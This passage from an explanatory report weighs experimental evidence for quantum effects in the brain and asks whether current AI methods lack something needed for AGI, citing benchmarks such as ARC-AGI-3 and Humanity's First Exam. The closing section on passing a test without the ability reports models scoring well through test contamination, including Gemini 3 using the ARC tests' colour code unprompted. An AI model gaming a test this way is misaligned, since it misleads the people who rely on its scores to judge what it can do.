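| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% ± 5 |

The mice needed about 45% more xenon when its nuclei had spin. Mass is unlikely to explain the difference, since the jump occurs between xenon-131 and xenon-132, whose masses differ by less than 1%. Li and colleagues also gave figures for xenon alone, from 70% to 105%, but these were calculated, and mice cannot breathe the highest concentration because air cannot be more than 100% xenon.

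If the result is right, a quantum property of xenon's nucleus, its spin, changes how well the drug works on the brain. Li and colleagues suggested that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anaesthetic effect. Other explanations require much weaker assumptions. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021), Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues fitted the figures with a model in which xenon's spin alters the products of a reaction, a mechanism like the one proposed for robins.

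Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that nobody has found radical pairs where xenon acts, and that there is no light in the brain to create them. They propose that nuclear spin affects how easily xenon passes through chiral molecules, which differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Proteins and cell membranes contain many of these molecules. This explanation doesn't need entanglement between distant parts of the brain. As a cheap first test, they suggest checking whether xenon isotopes dissolve differently in oil.

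Wang and Ozturk stress that everything depends on whether the effect is real, and Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) also treat the result as unconfirmed in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*. No independent replication appears to have been published.

Isotopes also provide a way to test Fisher's theory of entangled phosphorus spins in calcium phosphate clusters. Nearly all natural calcium has no nuclear spin, but calcium-43 does, and its magnetism should disturb the phosphorus spins. Ma and Wang describe a 2020 experiment in which Chen, Li and colleagues injected the brains of anaesthetised mice with a substance that removes free calcium, which deepened the anaesthesia. Injecting calcium-40 or calcium-43 reversed the effect equally well.

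This counts against Fisher's theory, though not decisively. The theory predicts a difference only if enough of the injected calcium enters the clusters and the clusters affect the depth of anaesthesia. Nobody has yet observed entangled spins in such a cluster, in a brain or a test tube.

Lithium's two stable isotopes had different effects on hyperactive animals in a 2020 experiment by Ettenberg, Fisher and colleagues. But lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, so the two can behave differently for reasons other than nuclear spin. A later laboratory study found that they also affect calcium phosphate formation differently, and attributed this to the difference in mass. *Psychedelics and the quantum brain*, a 2026 proposal for further isotope tests of Fisher's idea, therefore requires researchers to rule out differences in how much of a drug reaches the blood before attributing an effect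 to nuclear spin.

### A signal in brain scans

Kerskens and López Pérez (2018) made the boldest claim, about whole human brains, in *Cardiac-evoked long-range quantum entanglement in the conscious brain*. They put 40 volunteers in an MRI scanner, which detects the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. They used an unusual pulse sequence meant to suppress the normal signal and leave one from linked pairs of spins. A burst of signal lasting about a quarter of a second followed each heartbeat in all 40 volunteers, but only when they were awake.

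Kerskens and López Pérez's 2022 paper borrows an argument from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. If two quantum systems become entangled while interacting only through a third thing, that third thing can't be classical. They conclude that some unknown quantum process in the brain entangles the nuclei in the brain's water. In later work with another colleague, they reported that features of the MRI signal correlated with performance on memory tests.

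The argument requires that the spins be entangled and that no ordinary interaction link them. In a 2023 comment on the paper, Warren disputes both points. Nuclei in any liquid act on one another magnetically over long distances, which can produce this kind of signal outside the brain. Each heartbeat also pushes blood through the head and moves the tissue. Warren argues that this movement could switch the signal on and off, and that small changes to the scanner's pulse sequence can create or remove it. Kerskens and López Pérez replied that they had controlled for such effects.

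*Evidence for Bures–Wasserstein Boundary Dynamics in the Living Human Brain* (2025) acknowledges that the signal's link with the heartbeat doesn't establish its cause, since ordinary movement of blood and tissue has the same rhythm, but argues that the signal's detailed structure rules out such movement. This argument might persuade other physicists if several laboratories found the same structure, but as of April 2026 Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication of the original signal.

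The signal's difference between waking and sleep is weaker evidence of a link to consciousness than it sounds, because blood flow, breathing and heart rate also change when people fall asleep. Researchers could test for such a link by scanning a container of fluid that pulses like a brain, since the signal should not appear there if it depends on consciousness.

### The search for radiation from collapse

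Some experiments have tested the physics behind Orch OR without living tissue. Penrose's formula for how long a superposition takes to collapse matches one that the physicist Lajos Diósi derived separately, but Diósi also proposed an equation for how the collapse happens. In that equation, random noise constantly jostles every particle. Jostled charged particles give off radiation, so matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

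The amount depends on R₀, the length over which each particle's mass is spread out. If a particle were a point, its gravitational self-energy would be infinite and superpositions would collapse at once. Penrose suggested setting R₀ to the distance over which a nucleus spreads in the material, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a cold germanium crystal.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks almost all cosmic rays. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant range of energies and expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. The number of extra events the theory predicts for their detector is

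(1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³)/R₀³.

With Penrose's value for R₀, the theory predicts about 140,000 events. The experiment therefore excluded this version of the theory by a huge margin. To agree with the data, R₀ has to be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

Two later searches found no sign of the radiation either. XENONnT, an experiment built to look for dark matter, has raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, according to Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*

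A larger R₀ keeps Diósi's equation viable but makes Orch OR harder to defend. Hameroff and Penrose's estimate assumes that each nucleus shifts by only about its own size. If the mass of the nucleus is spread over a distance nearly 200,000 times as great, such a shift hardly changes where the mass is, and the self-energy almost vanishes. By a rough calculation, shifting every atom in the brain by that much would not produce a collapse within 25 milliseconds. Orch OR would need much larger shifts, which decohere faster.

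Penrose can avoid all this by rejecting Diósi's equation. He never specified an equation for how collapse happens, so his argument doesn't predict radiation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, say that nobody has tested the formula for the collapse time by itself. Noise that is weaker at high frequencies could also produce collapse with less radiation, though other experiments limit this possibility.

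*Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a model in which collapse involves no noise, and so no radiation. Testing it would require interference experiments with objects approaching the Planck mass, about 22 micrograms, which is very large for such experiments. Penrose and three colleagues once proposed testing the collapse time more directly, by putting a tiny mirror in a superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. Nobody has yet isolated a mirror well enough to do this.

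### Wiest's case for a quantum substrate

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that these findings are more convincing together than separately. Wiest starts with anaesthetics, whose strength closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil. Half a dose of one plus half a dose of another also usually works like a full dose. Wiest takes this as a sign that they all act mainly on one target. A large 2008 review found that no combination of ion channels (the pores that carry electrical signals in neurons) fitted the evidence, but it didn't exclude microtubules. In a computer model, the strength of several anaesthetics matched how well they bind to tubulin.

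Wiest also cites the experiments on light in microtubules, Bandyopadhyay's resonances, the xenon result and the MRI signal. He adds findings from psychology that the mathematics of quantum probability describes well. People often judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, and their answers to two questions can depend on which is asked first.

The argument from anaesthetics is the most interesting one, but many proteins have greasy pockets, and drugs that dissolve in oil would tend to bind to all of them. There is also direct evidence that anaesthetics act on other targets. Wiest accepts that isoflurane acts partly through receptors for the brain chemical GABA, because mice without working GABA receptors are somewhat resistant to it. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice were resistant when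 their ryanodine receptor, a protein that controls calcium inside cells, had been altered so that isoflurane could not activate it.

*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* recounts a broader objection from Bernard Baars and David Edelman, that microtubules are also in every plant cell and in parts of the brain that have little to do with consciousness. Wiest answers that only microtubules in an organised joint quantum state matter for consciousness. That would explain why the others don't produce it, but nobody has detected such a state.

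The same review finds better support for using quantum mathematics in psychology than for quantum physics in the brain, and notes that large networks of ordinary neurons might produce the patterns of judgement that the mathematics describes. A laptop can calculate with quantum probabilities, so a brain whose behaviour fits those probabilities need not contain any superpositions.

The drug studies suggest that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, and the light experiments suggest that microtubules have unusual optical properties, but no experiment has shown that the drugs work by affecting those properties in a living brain.

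| Result | A quantum effect occurs | It affects neural function | It performs computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | Yes, though briefer than first thought | Does not apply | No evidence |
| Bird navigation | Yes, in the purified protein | Probably, through the eye | No evidence |
| Energy transfer in microtubules (Kalra) | Coherent transfer not shown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Light from microtubules (Babcock) | Probably, but emission rate not measured | Not tested | Not tested |
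| Microtubule drug in rats (Khan) | Not tested | Microtubules may affect anaesthesia | Not tested |
| Xenon isotopes in mice (Li) | Yes, if the result holds up | Yes, if the result holds up | Not tested |
| Calcium isotopes in mice (Chen) | No sign of one | No difference found | Not tested |
| MRI signal (Kerskens and López Pérez) | Disputed | Only a correlation with being awake | Not tested |
| Radiation from collapse (Donadi) | Simplest version excluded | Not tested | Not tested |

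## Would a quantum brain put AGI out of reach?

If future experiments confirmed the quantum theories and showed that the brain relies on delicate superpositions, that alone would not show that AGI is impossible, or even far off. A sceptic would need five premises to reach either conclusion.

1. The brain uses quantum effects beyond those of ordinary chemistry.
2. These effects carry out computations.
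3. People's intelligent behaviour depends on those computations.
4. Nothing that works differently could produce the same behaviour.
5. No machine could reproduce the effects.

Experiments have not established the first premise for the effects these theories describe, and even if it is true, the argument still depends on the other four.

### Whether intelligence would depend on the quantum effects

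A quantum effect can change what a cell does without computing anything. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) treats a process inside a cell as relevant to how well the brain performs tasks only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Suppose an effect in a neuron's microtubules raises the neuron's chance of firing in some situation from 50% to 60%. A classical model can leave out the microtubules and use the 60% figure.

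Entanglement between neurons is harder to summarise, but a program can still simulate it. If two neurons each hold one of a pair of spins that always give opposite results, the program can choose the first neuron's result at random and give the second the opposite one. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that, for some combinations of measurements, separate classical objects can't match the correlations unless they exchange messages. But a program that models both neurons in one memory can pass information freely between them.

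If the brain contained a quantum computer, it is unclear what people would use it for. Quantum computers are best known for their enormous advantage in finding the prime factors of very large numbers, which people are very bad at. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to Penrose, that there is no evidence that brains can efficiently solve NP-hard problems, let alone uncomputable ones. Conventional computers can now do many things that people are unusually good at, including mathematical research.

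*Simulating Cognition with Quantum Computers* (2019) argues that thought is beyond classical computers because it is non-commutative, meaning that the order of operations matters. People do answer two questions differently depending on which comes first. But order also matters in arithmetic that a pocket calculator can do. Starting from 3, doubling and then adding one gives 7, while adding one and then doubling gives 8.

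Many quantum theories of the brain are about consciousness and do not claim that intelligent behaviour needs quantum effects. Hartmut Neven proposes that experience arises when a superposition forms, whereas Orch OR holds that it arises when the superposition collapses. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) concludes that on either theory today's AI systems could not be conscious, because they run on classical bits, but a quantum computer might be. A lack of consciousness does not by itself limit what classical machines can do. Penrose, however, thinks that mathematical understanding requires consciousness, and that a machine without it would therefore also fail at certain tasks.

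### The cost of simulating a quantum system

Standard quantum mechanics doesn't support the idea that a quantum brain could do things no ordinary computer can calculate, though people sometimes assume it. A classical computer can simulate a quantum computation with ordinary arithmetic. Three qubits, for example, have eight basic states, from 000 to 111, each with an amplitude. To simulate a step of the computation, the classical computer multiplies these amplitudes, usually in pairs or groups of four, by a small table of numbers. At the end it turns the amplitudes into probabilities and picks a result with a random number.

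A classical computer simulating a quantum brain has to round the amplitudes, but it can round them as finely as anyone likes, and a brain full of thermal noise can hardly depend on the hundredth decimal place. The history of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle can give the impression that a classical computer isn't enough. But as Landgrebe and Smith recount, Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer because he wanted perfect simulation, which rounding rules out.

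The difficulty is the number of amplitudes, which doubles with each extra qubit, so n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes. The table assumes eight bytes per amplitude.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About 8 kilobytes, less than a small photograph |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 9 million gigabytes |
| 300 | About 2 × 10⁹⁰ | Impossible, as the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms |

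*Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) shows how quickly this uses up a real machine's memory. One chip of the German supercomputer JUPITER can hold the state of 33 qubits in its fastest memory, but 46 qubits need 8,192 chips. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) reports a 50-qubit simulation on the same machine, which has about 24,000 chips. A computer with too little memory can instead add up the contributions to each amplitude one at a time, but then the running time grows exponentially.

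A classical computer might be able to simulate a quantum brain in principle but not in practice. The computation required depends on how many parts share a joint quantum state. Chandaria and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that if the brain's workings depend substantially on quantum coherence, simulating it classically would be impractical on any hardware that could exist. Describing a billion separate groups of ten qubits takes about a trillion amplitudes, which would fit on a single large hard drive. In Fisher's theory, a pair of entangled Posner molecules contains twelve phosphorus spins, so describing their joint state takes only 4,096 amplitudes, though a large network of entangled molecules could take vastly more.

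At the other extreme, Orch OR's 25-millisecond event puts 20 billion tubulins in one superposition. If each tubulin is a qubit, the number of amplitudes in their joint state has about six billion digits. Some joint states have regularities that allow a calculation with far fewer steps, but if the brain used states without such regularities, no classical computer could simulate the event directly.

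### Quantum computers and copied brains

A quantum computer would avoid this problem, because it can represent the amplitudes of n qubits with n qubits. Richard Feynman suggested in the early 1980s that quantum machines could simulate quantum physics. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that they could do so efficiently for any system in which each part interacts with only a few others at a time, which includes many systems in nature.

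Simulating the Orch OR event would take at least 20 billion reliable qubits, far more than any existing machine has. The builders would also need to know the equations that govern the brain and its starting state, which Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could obtain. These serious practical obstacles would delay a simulated brain or make it infeasible, but not impossible in principle.

Under the no-cloning theorem, no process, even one run on a perfect quantum computer, can copy an unknown quantum state and leave the original intact. As Aaronson discusses, nobody could make a faithful copy of a living person on a computer if personality and memory depended on the exact quantum state of the brain. But AGI doesn't require a copy of anyone, just as parents produce new intelligent brains without copying the quantum state of their own.

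### Physics that no computer could calculate

Penrose accepts that ordinary quantum mechanics is no obstacle to simulating the brain. According to *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms*, he reasons that existing physical theories are computational and appear to underlie all of chemistry and biology, so an enormous program based on them would contain artificial mathematicians equivalent to human ones. He thinks results like Gödel's and Turing's rule this out, and infers that the true laws of physics must be non-computational.

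If Penrose were right about those laws, no digital computer could simulate the brain's physics, no matter how large it was or how long it ran. Aaronson admires Penrose for seeing that the argument has to go this far. When a biologist asked Aaronson how anyone could be confident of simulating something as poorly understood as the brain, he answered that the relevant question was about physics. If the known laws cover everything that happens in a brain, a big enough computer with the right starting conditions could simulate it atom by atom.

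Aaronson sees no good reason to believe in non-computable physics, and his earlier essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) also rejects it. Penrose's examples don't provide a reason. In talks, he has shown chess positions in which a wall of pawns makes a draw obvious to people, while a program such as Fritz rates one side as far ahead. This is a weakness in Fritz that a better program could fix. He also shows three shapes made of squares that can tile an infinite plane, though the pattern isn't obvious. No program can decide for every set of such shapes whether it tiles the plane, but finding the answer for one set doesn't require that ability, and nobody has shown that people have it.

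*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) disagrees with Penrose on a different point, arguing that non-computable processes in the brain would not necessarily require new physics. For example, Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can if its connection strengths were real numbers with infinitely many digits. A single connection strength could then encode the solution to Turing's halting problem, with the nth binary digit recording whether the nth program stops.

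The network would need to read those digits exactly. A connection accurate to one part in a million provides only about 20 binary digits, and noise makes the rest unreadable. Carlsmith cites a study's estimate that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information. The true figure may be higher, but any finite number of digits would fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

Even if the brain did use non-computable physics, engineers might be able to use it too. A program on its own can't produce truly random numbers, because its instructions determine every digit. ERNIE, the machine that has picked the winners of Britain's Premium Bonds since 1957, gets its random numbers from physical noise. Similarly, a computer that needed Penrose's kind of collapse could include a component in which that collapse happens. Such a component might be very hard to build, but microtubules are made of ordinary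 matter, and Penrose's theory doesn't imply that only living things can contain the right arrangement of it. The result would be an artificial general intelligence, although not a purely digital one.

Non-computable physics also wouldn't prevent a program from matching a person's behaviour. People live for a limited time and can distinguish only so many situations, so a finite table could in principle list a suitable response to each one. Aaronson notes that such a table would not fit in the observable universe even if it covered only conversations of up to five minutes. A sceptic therefore needs a further argument that every program with human-level abilities, not just this table, would be impossibly large.

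### How much computing power a brain is worth

Before language models became widely useful, some forecasters estimated when AGI would arrive by asking when computers would match the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's report was one of the most careful attempts to measure that power. It counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications by a computer, and its main estimate goes roughly like this.

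1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.
4. The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer with the right software could match the brain at any cognitive task using 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. He put the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Fugaku, a leading supercomputer at the time, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. But Carlsmith considered only non-quantum computers and left quantum processes in the brain out of the estimate.

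Including microtubules could raise the figure enormously. An endnote in the Open Philanthropy report quotes an estimate of 10²⁸ operations a second by Tuszyński, one of Hameroff's collaborators. Fugaku would take about 800 years to perform that many operations. The estimate is ten trillion times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, a gap of about 43 doublings, which would take 86 years to close if the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years. The estimate covers only tubulins switching between states. If they shared a large superposition, a classical simulation could need exponentially more computing power.

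The brain's low power use is a reason to doubt the estimate. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle. If each of the 10²⁸ operations per second erased a bit, the brain would need about 30 megawatts, but it runs on about 20 watts. The limit doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing, such as those of a quantum computation before measurement. For the estimate to hold, the microtubules would therefore have to do nearly all their work without erasing information.

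A higher figure would matter most for brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software. The computing power needed depends on how detailed the copy has to be. Carlsmith reports estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that simulates the random behaviour of single molecules. If thinking depended on quantum states inside neurons, the simpler models would leave out something essential, and emulation might have to wait for large quantum computers.

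Emulation faces obstacles even without quantum effects. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

Quantum effects in the brain would matter much less for AI built on other principles. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. Someone building a brick bridge across the same river can study the old one to estimate how many bricks would be enough, but a different design might need far fewer. Similarly, quantum effects would make the brain harder to copy, but they wouldn't make the tasks it performs any harder.

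The discovery would still remove one argument for optimism, because the brain could no longer be cited as a classical machine that has general intelligence and runs on 20 watts. The case for AGI on conventional chips would then have to rest on what conventional AI systems can do. In 2020 that would have left the case much weaker, because AI systems had few of the relevant abilities. By late 2026, systems running on conventional chips had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than a typical person.

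## Do current methods lack something that will take decades to find?

A sceptic can accept that conventional chips could support AGI and still think AGI needs discoveries nobody has made. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 list, collects arguments of this kind going back to 1988. Critics said machine learning needed too much data, couldn't apply what it learned on one task to another, and lacked causal models and common sense.

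### The AAAI survey

The usual evidence that most researchers think current methods lack something is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), published in March 2025 in a report on the field's future. It had 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics, and 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

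The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, but the question covered every current approach. The question also set no time limit, so someone who expected a new approach to produce AGI within five years could have answered "very unlikely". Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on (only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% may not represent all 475 respondents.

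According to The Decoder, the 24 researchers behind the report thought existing systems were poor at long-term planning and causal reasoning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked a human-like memory for events. Over 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need a system at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit symbols and rules.

OpenAI had released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, while the researchers were still working on the report. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers, and its developers reward it in training when the steps lead to a correct answer. By late 2026 all the leading models worked this way. It is unclear whether this counts as scaling up the approaches of 2024. If it doesn't, the 76% may have been right that scaling wouldn't be enough, but developers had already found the next idea.

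### Learning from little data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in 2018 that deep learning was "data hungry". Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. LeCun points out that children also learn by looking. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, but the total comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model.

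François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, more training adds to what a model can recall but doesn't help with a task unlike anything in the training data. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, has a different hidden rule for changing a coloured grid, and the solver must infer the rule from a few examples. Language models grew enormously over the next five years but remained poor at these puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning models then made rapid progress.

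The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models still work well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. People can reason about things they know little about. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this ability with games that have no instructions, words or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The foundation keeps most of the games secret.

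A model that finishes a level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap, where *h* is the number of actions a good human player needs. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the number of actions a person typically takes, so finishing every level as slowly as the rules allow would score about 4%. The best score at launch in March was 0.5%, so the models were failing at nearly everything beyond the introductory levels.

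| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its score in the standard set-up was 70.3%, which means it used about 19% more actions than the human baseline if it was equally efficient on every level (1/√0.703 ≈ 1.19). That baseline is better than an average person's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could accept a game that only two of them finished.

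In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* said that language models' poor results on interactive games suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Most of the gap closed within eight months, at least on these games. Training a model still takes far more text than a child hears, but a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game from a small number of moves.

### Learning on the job

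Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that the most important missing ability is learning on the job. A new employee becomes useful over several months by making mistakes and picking up how the firm works, while a language model begins each session knowing no more than it did at the start of the last. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next written notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes were.

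A larger model would have the same problem, because its weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Continuing to train it on new material can damage what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and nobody has fully solved it.

The two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups give some idea of what a model loses when it has to work from notes. In the standard one, ARC Prize lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, much like Patel's students. GPT-6 Astra did far better in the other set-up, which also kept its earlier reasoning. So notes leave out something important, at least for this model, but changing the software around it was enough to make up the difference. However, a game is much shorter than several months in a job, and playing it doesn't change the model's weights. This gap gave GPT-5 a zero on Hendrycks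 and colleagues' scale.

### Causal and world models

A causal model of a system lets one work out what would happen if something changed, even if it has never changed before. AI Impacts lists Marcus, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the psychologist Brenden Lake among those who thought deep learning had trouble acquiring such models. LeCun thinks that training on text can't produce a good model of the physical world, because people never write down most of what they know about it. He wants networks to learn from video by predicting what will happen in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel. According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, even video probably isn't enough, because a system that only watches doesn't learn how to act.

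In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) points to how the model played the ARC-AGI-3 games. In one, it kept a compact record of the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out exactly what each control did. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models like this, and calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them.

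Marcus also complains that outsiders don't know how the system works. If the system learned to build these models through training, then he was right that the ability was missing, but current methods could supply it. He says the key question is how robust the ability is. Astra's success doesn't refute LeCun's claim about the physical world, because the games have a few exact rules and are much easier to model than a kitchen.

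### Perception and reliability

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

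*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text, probably because reasoning cannot recover a detail the model failed to pick up from the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

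These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong and a wrong answer would look absurd. Consistency ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among a dozen large and small models, which suggests that it can improve a great deal without a new method.

Models have improved on older tests of this kind. In early 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that almost every leading model made mistakes on almost every set of simple problems, even after the researchers had removed faulty questions. SimpleBench is a test of everyday reasoning, and its makers used to advertise that people outperformed every model on it. They have now crossed that claim out, though their human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

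LeCun has argued that language models are inherently unreliable because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. But reasoning models can notice and correct their mistakes, so errors need not be permanent. These models now reach correct answers after writing far more than 10,000 tokens.

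AI agents still often fail at long tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An employer wouldn't accept a 46% success rate from a person for long, but a rate that doubles in seven months gives little sign of a fixed limit, unless researchers simply became better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

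### Physical skill

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave robot arm control as an example of a problem that had stayed unsolved for decades. More computing power helps less with robot control than with language, because the web has no store of recorded movements and forces comparable to its store of text, and robots collect new data slowly. Robots have since tidied unfamiliar homes, but not reliably.

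AAAI's chapter on embodied AI says that researchers can't yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. It adds that they may already have some or most of the building blocks, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles". The gap may take a long time to close, but it matters only for definitions of AGI that include physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes such work.

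### Inventing new concepts

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that many of AI's recent proofs are correct, but doubts that AI can create the concepts that make mathematics intelligible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he points out that training improves a system's performance at a goal people supply, such as predicting the next token. He asks what goal would have led a system to discover calculus or evolution, and what series of small improvements could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also thinks written texts are poor material for training AI to create concepts, because they record finished ideas and leave out the imagination that produced them.

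Klainerman's best example is about fifth-degree equations, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves them using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's results so far are more like Abel's than Galois's, and that is true of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read.

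The question about goals is less of an obstacle than it seems. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who discovered calculus. A system rewarded for solving hard problems might likewise invent concepts because they help it do so. Klainerman says those who predict an intelligence explosion should explain how this would happen. That is a reasonable demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that such a system can't invent concepts.

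Klainerman's standard is also very high. Most mathematicians, accountants and lawyers never create anything like Galois's theory, so a system could meet all the definitions of AGI compared earlier without creating one either. It may also be too early to judge, since Galois died in 1832 and his main work wasn't published until 1846. If an AI invented a concept that mathematicians adopted in their own work, that would be good evidence against Klainerman. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and will propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

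### Passing a test without the ability

Sceptics often reply to a high score by saying that the system passed without the ability the test was meant to measure. This can happen when the test questions were in the training data, but a model can also take a shortcut on questions it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that developers could have a model generate millions of puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. The model would then have practised on puzzles much like the hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although its instructions had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

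People can also put their own knowledge into the harness, which is the software around a model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers designed using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to its harness as well. But that harness preserved the model's own reasoning, which is very different from giving it a strategy that people worked out.

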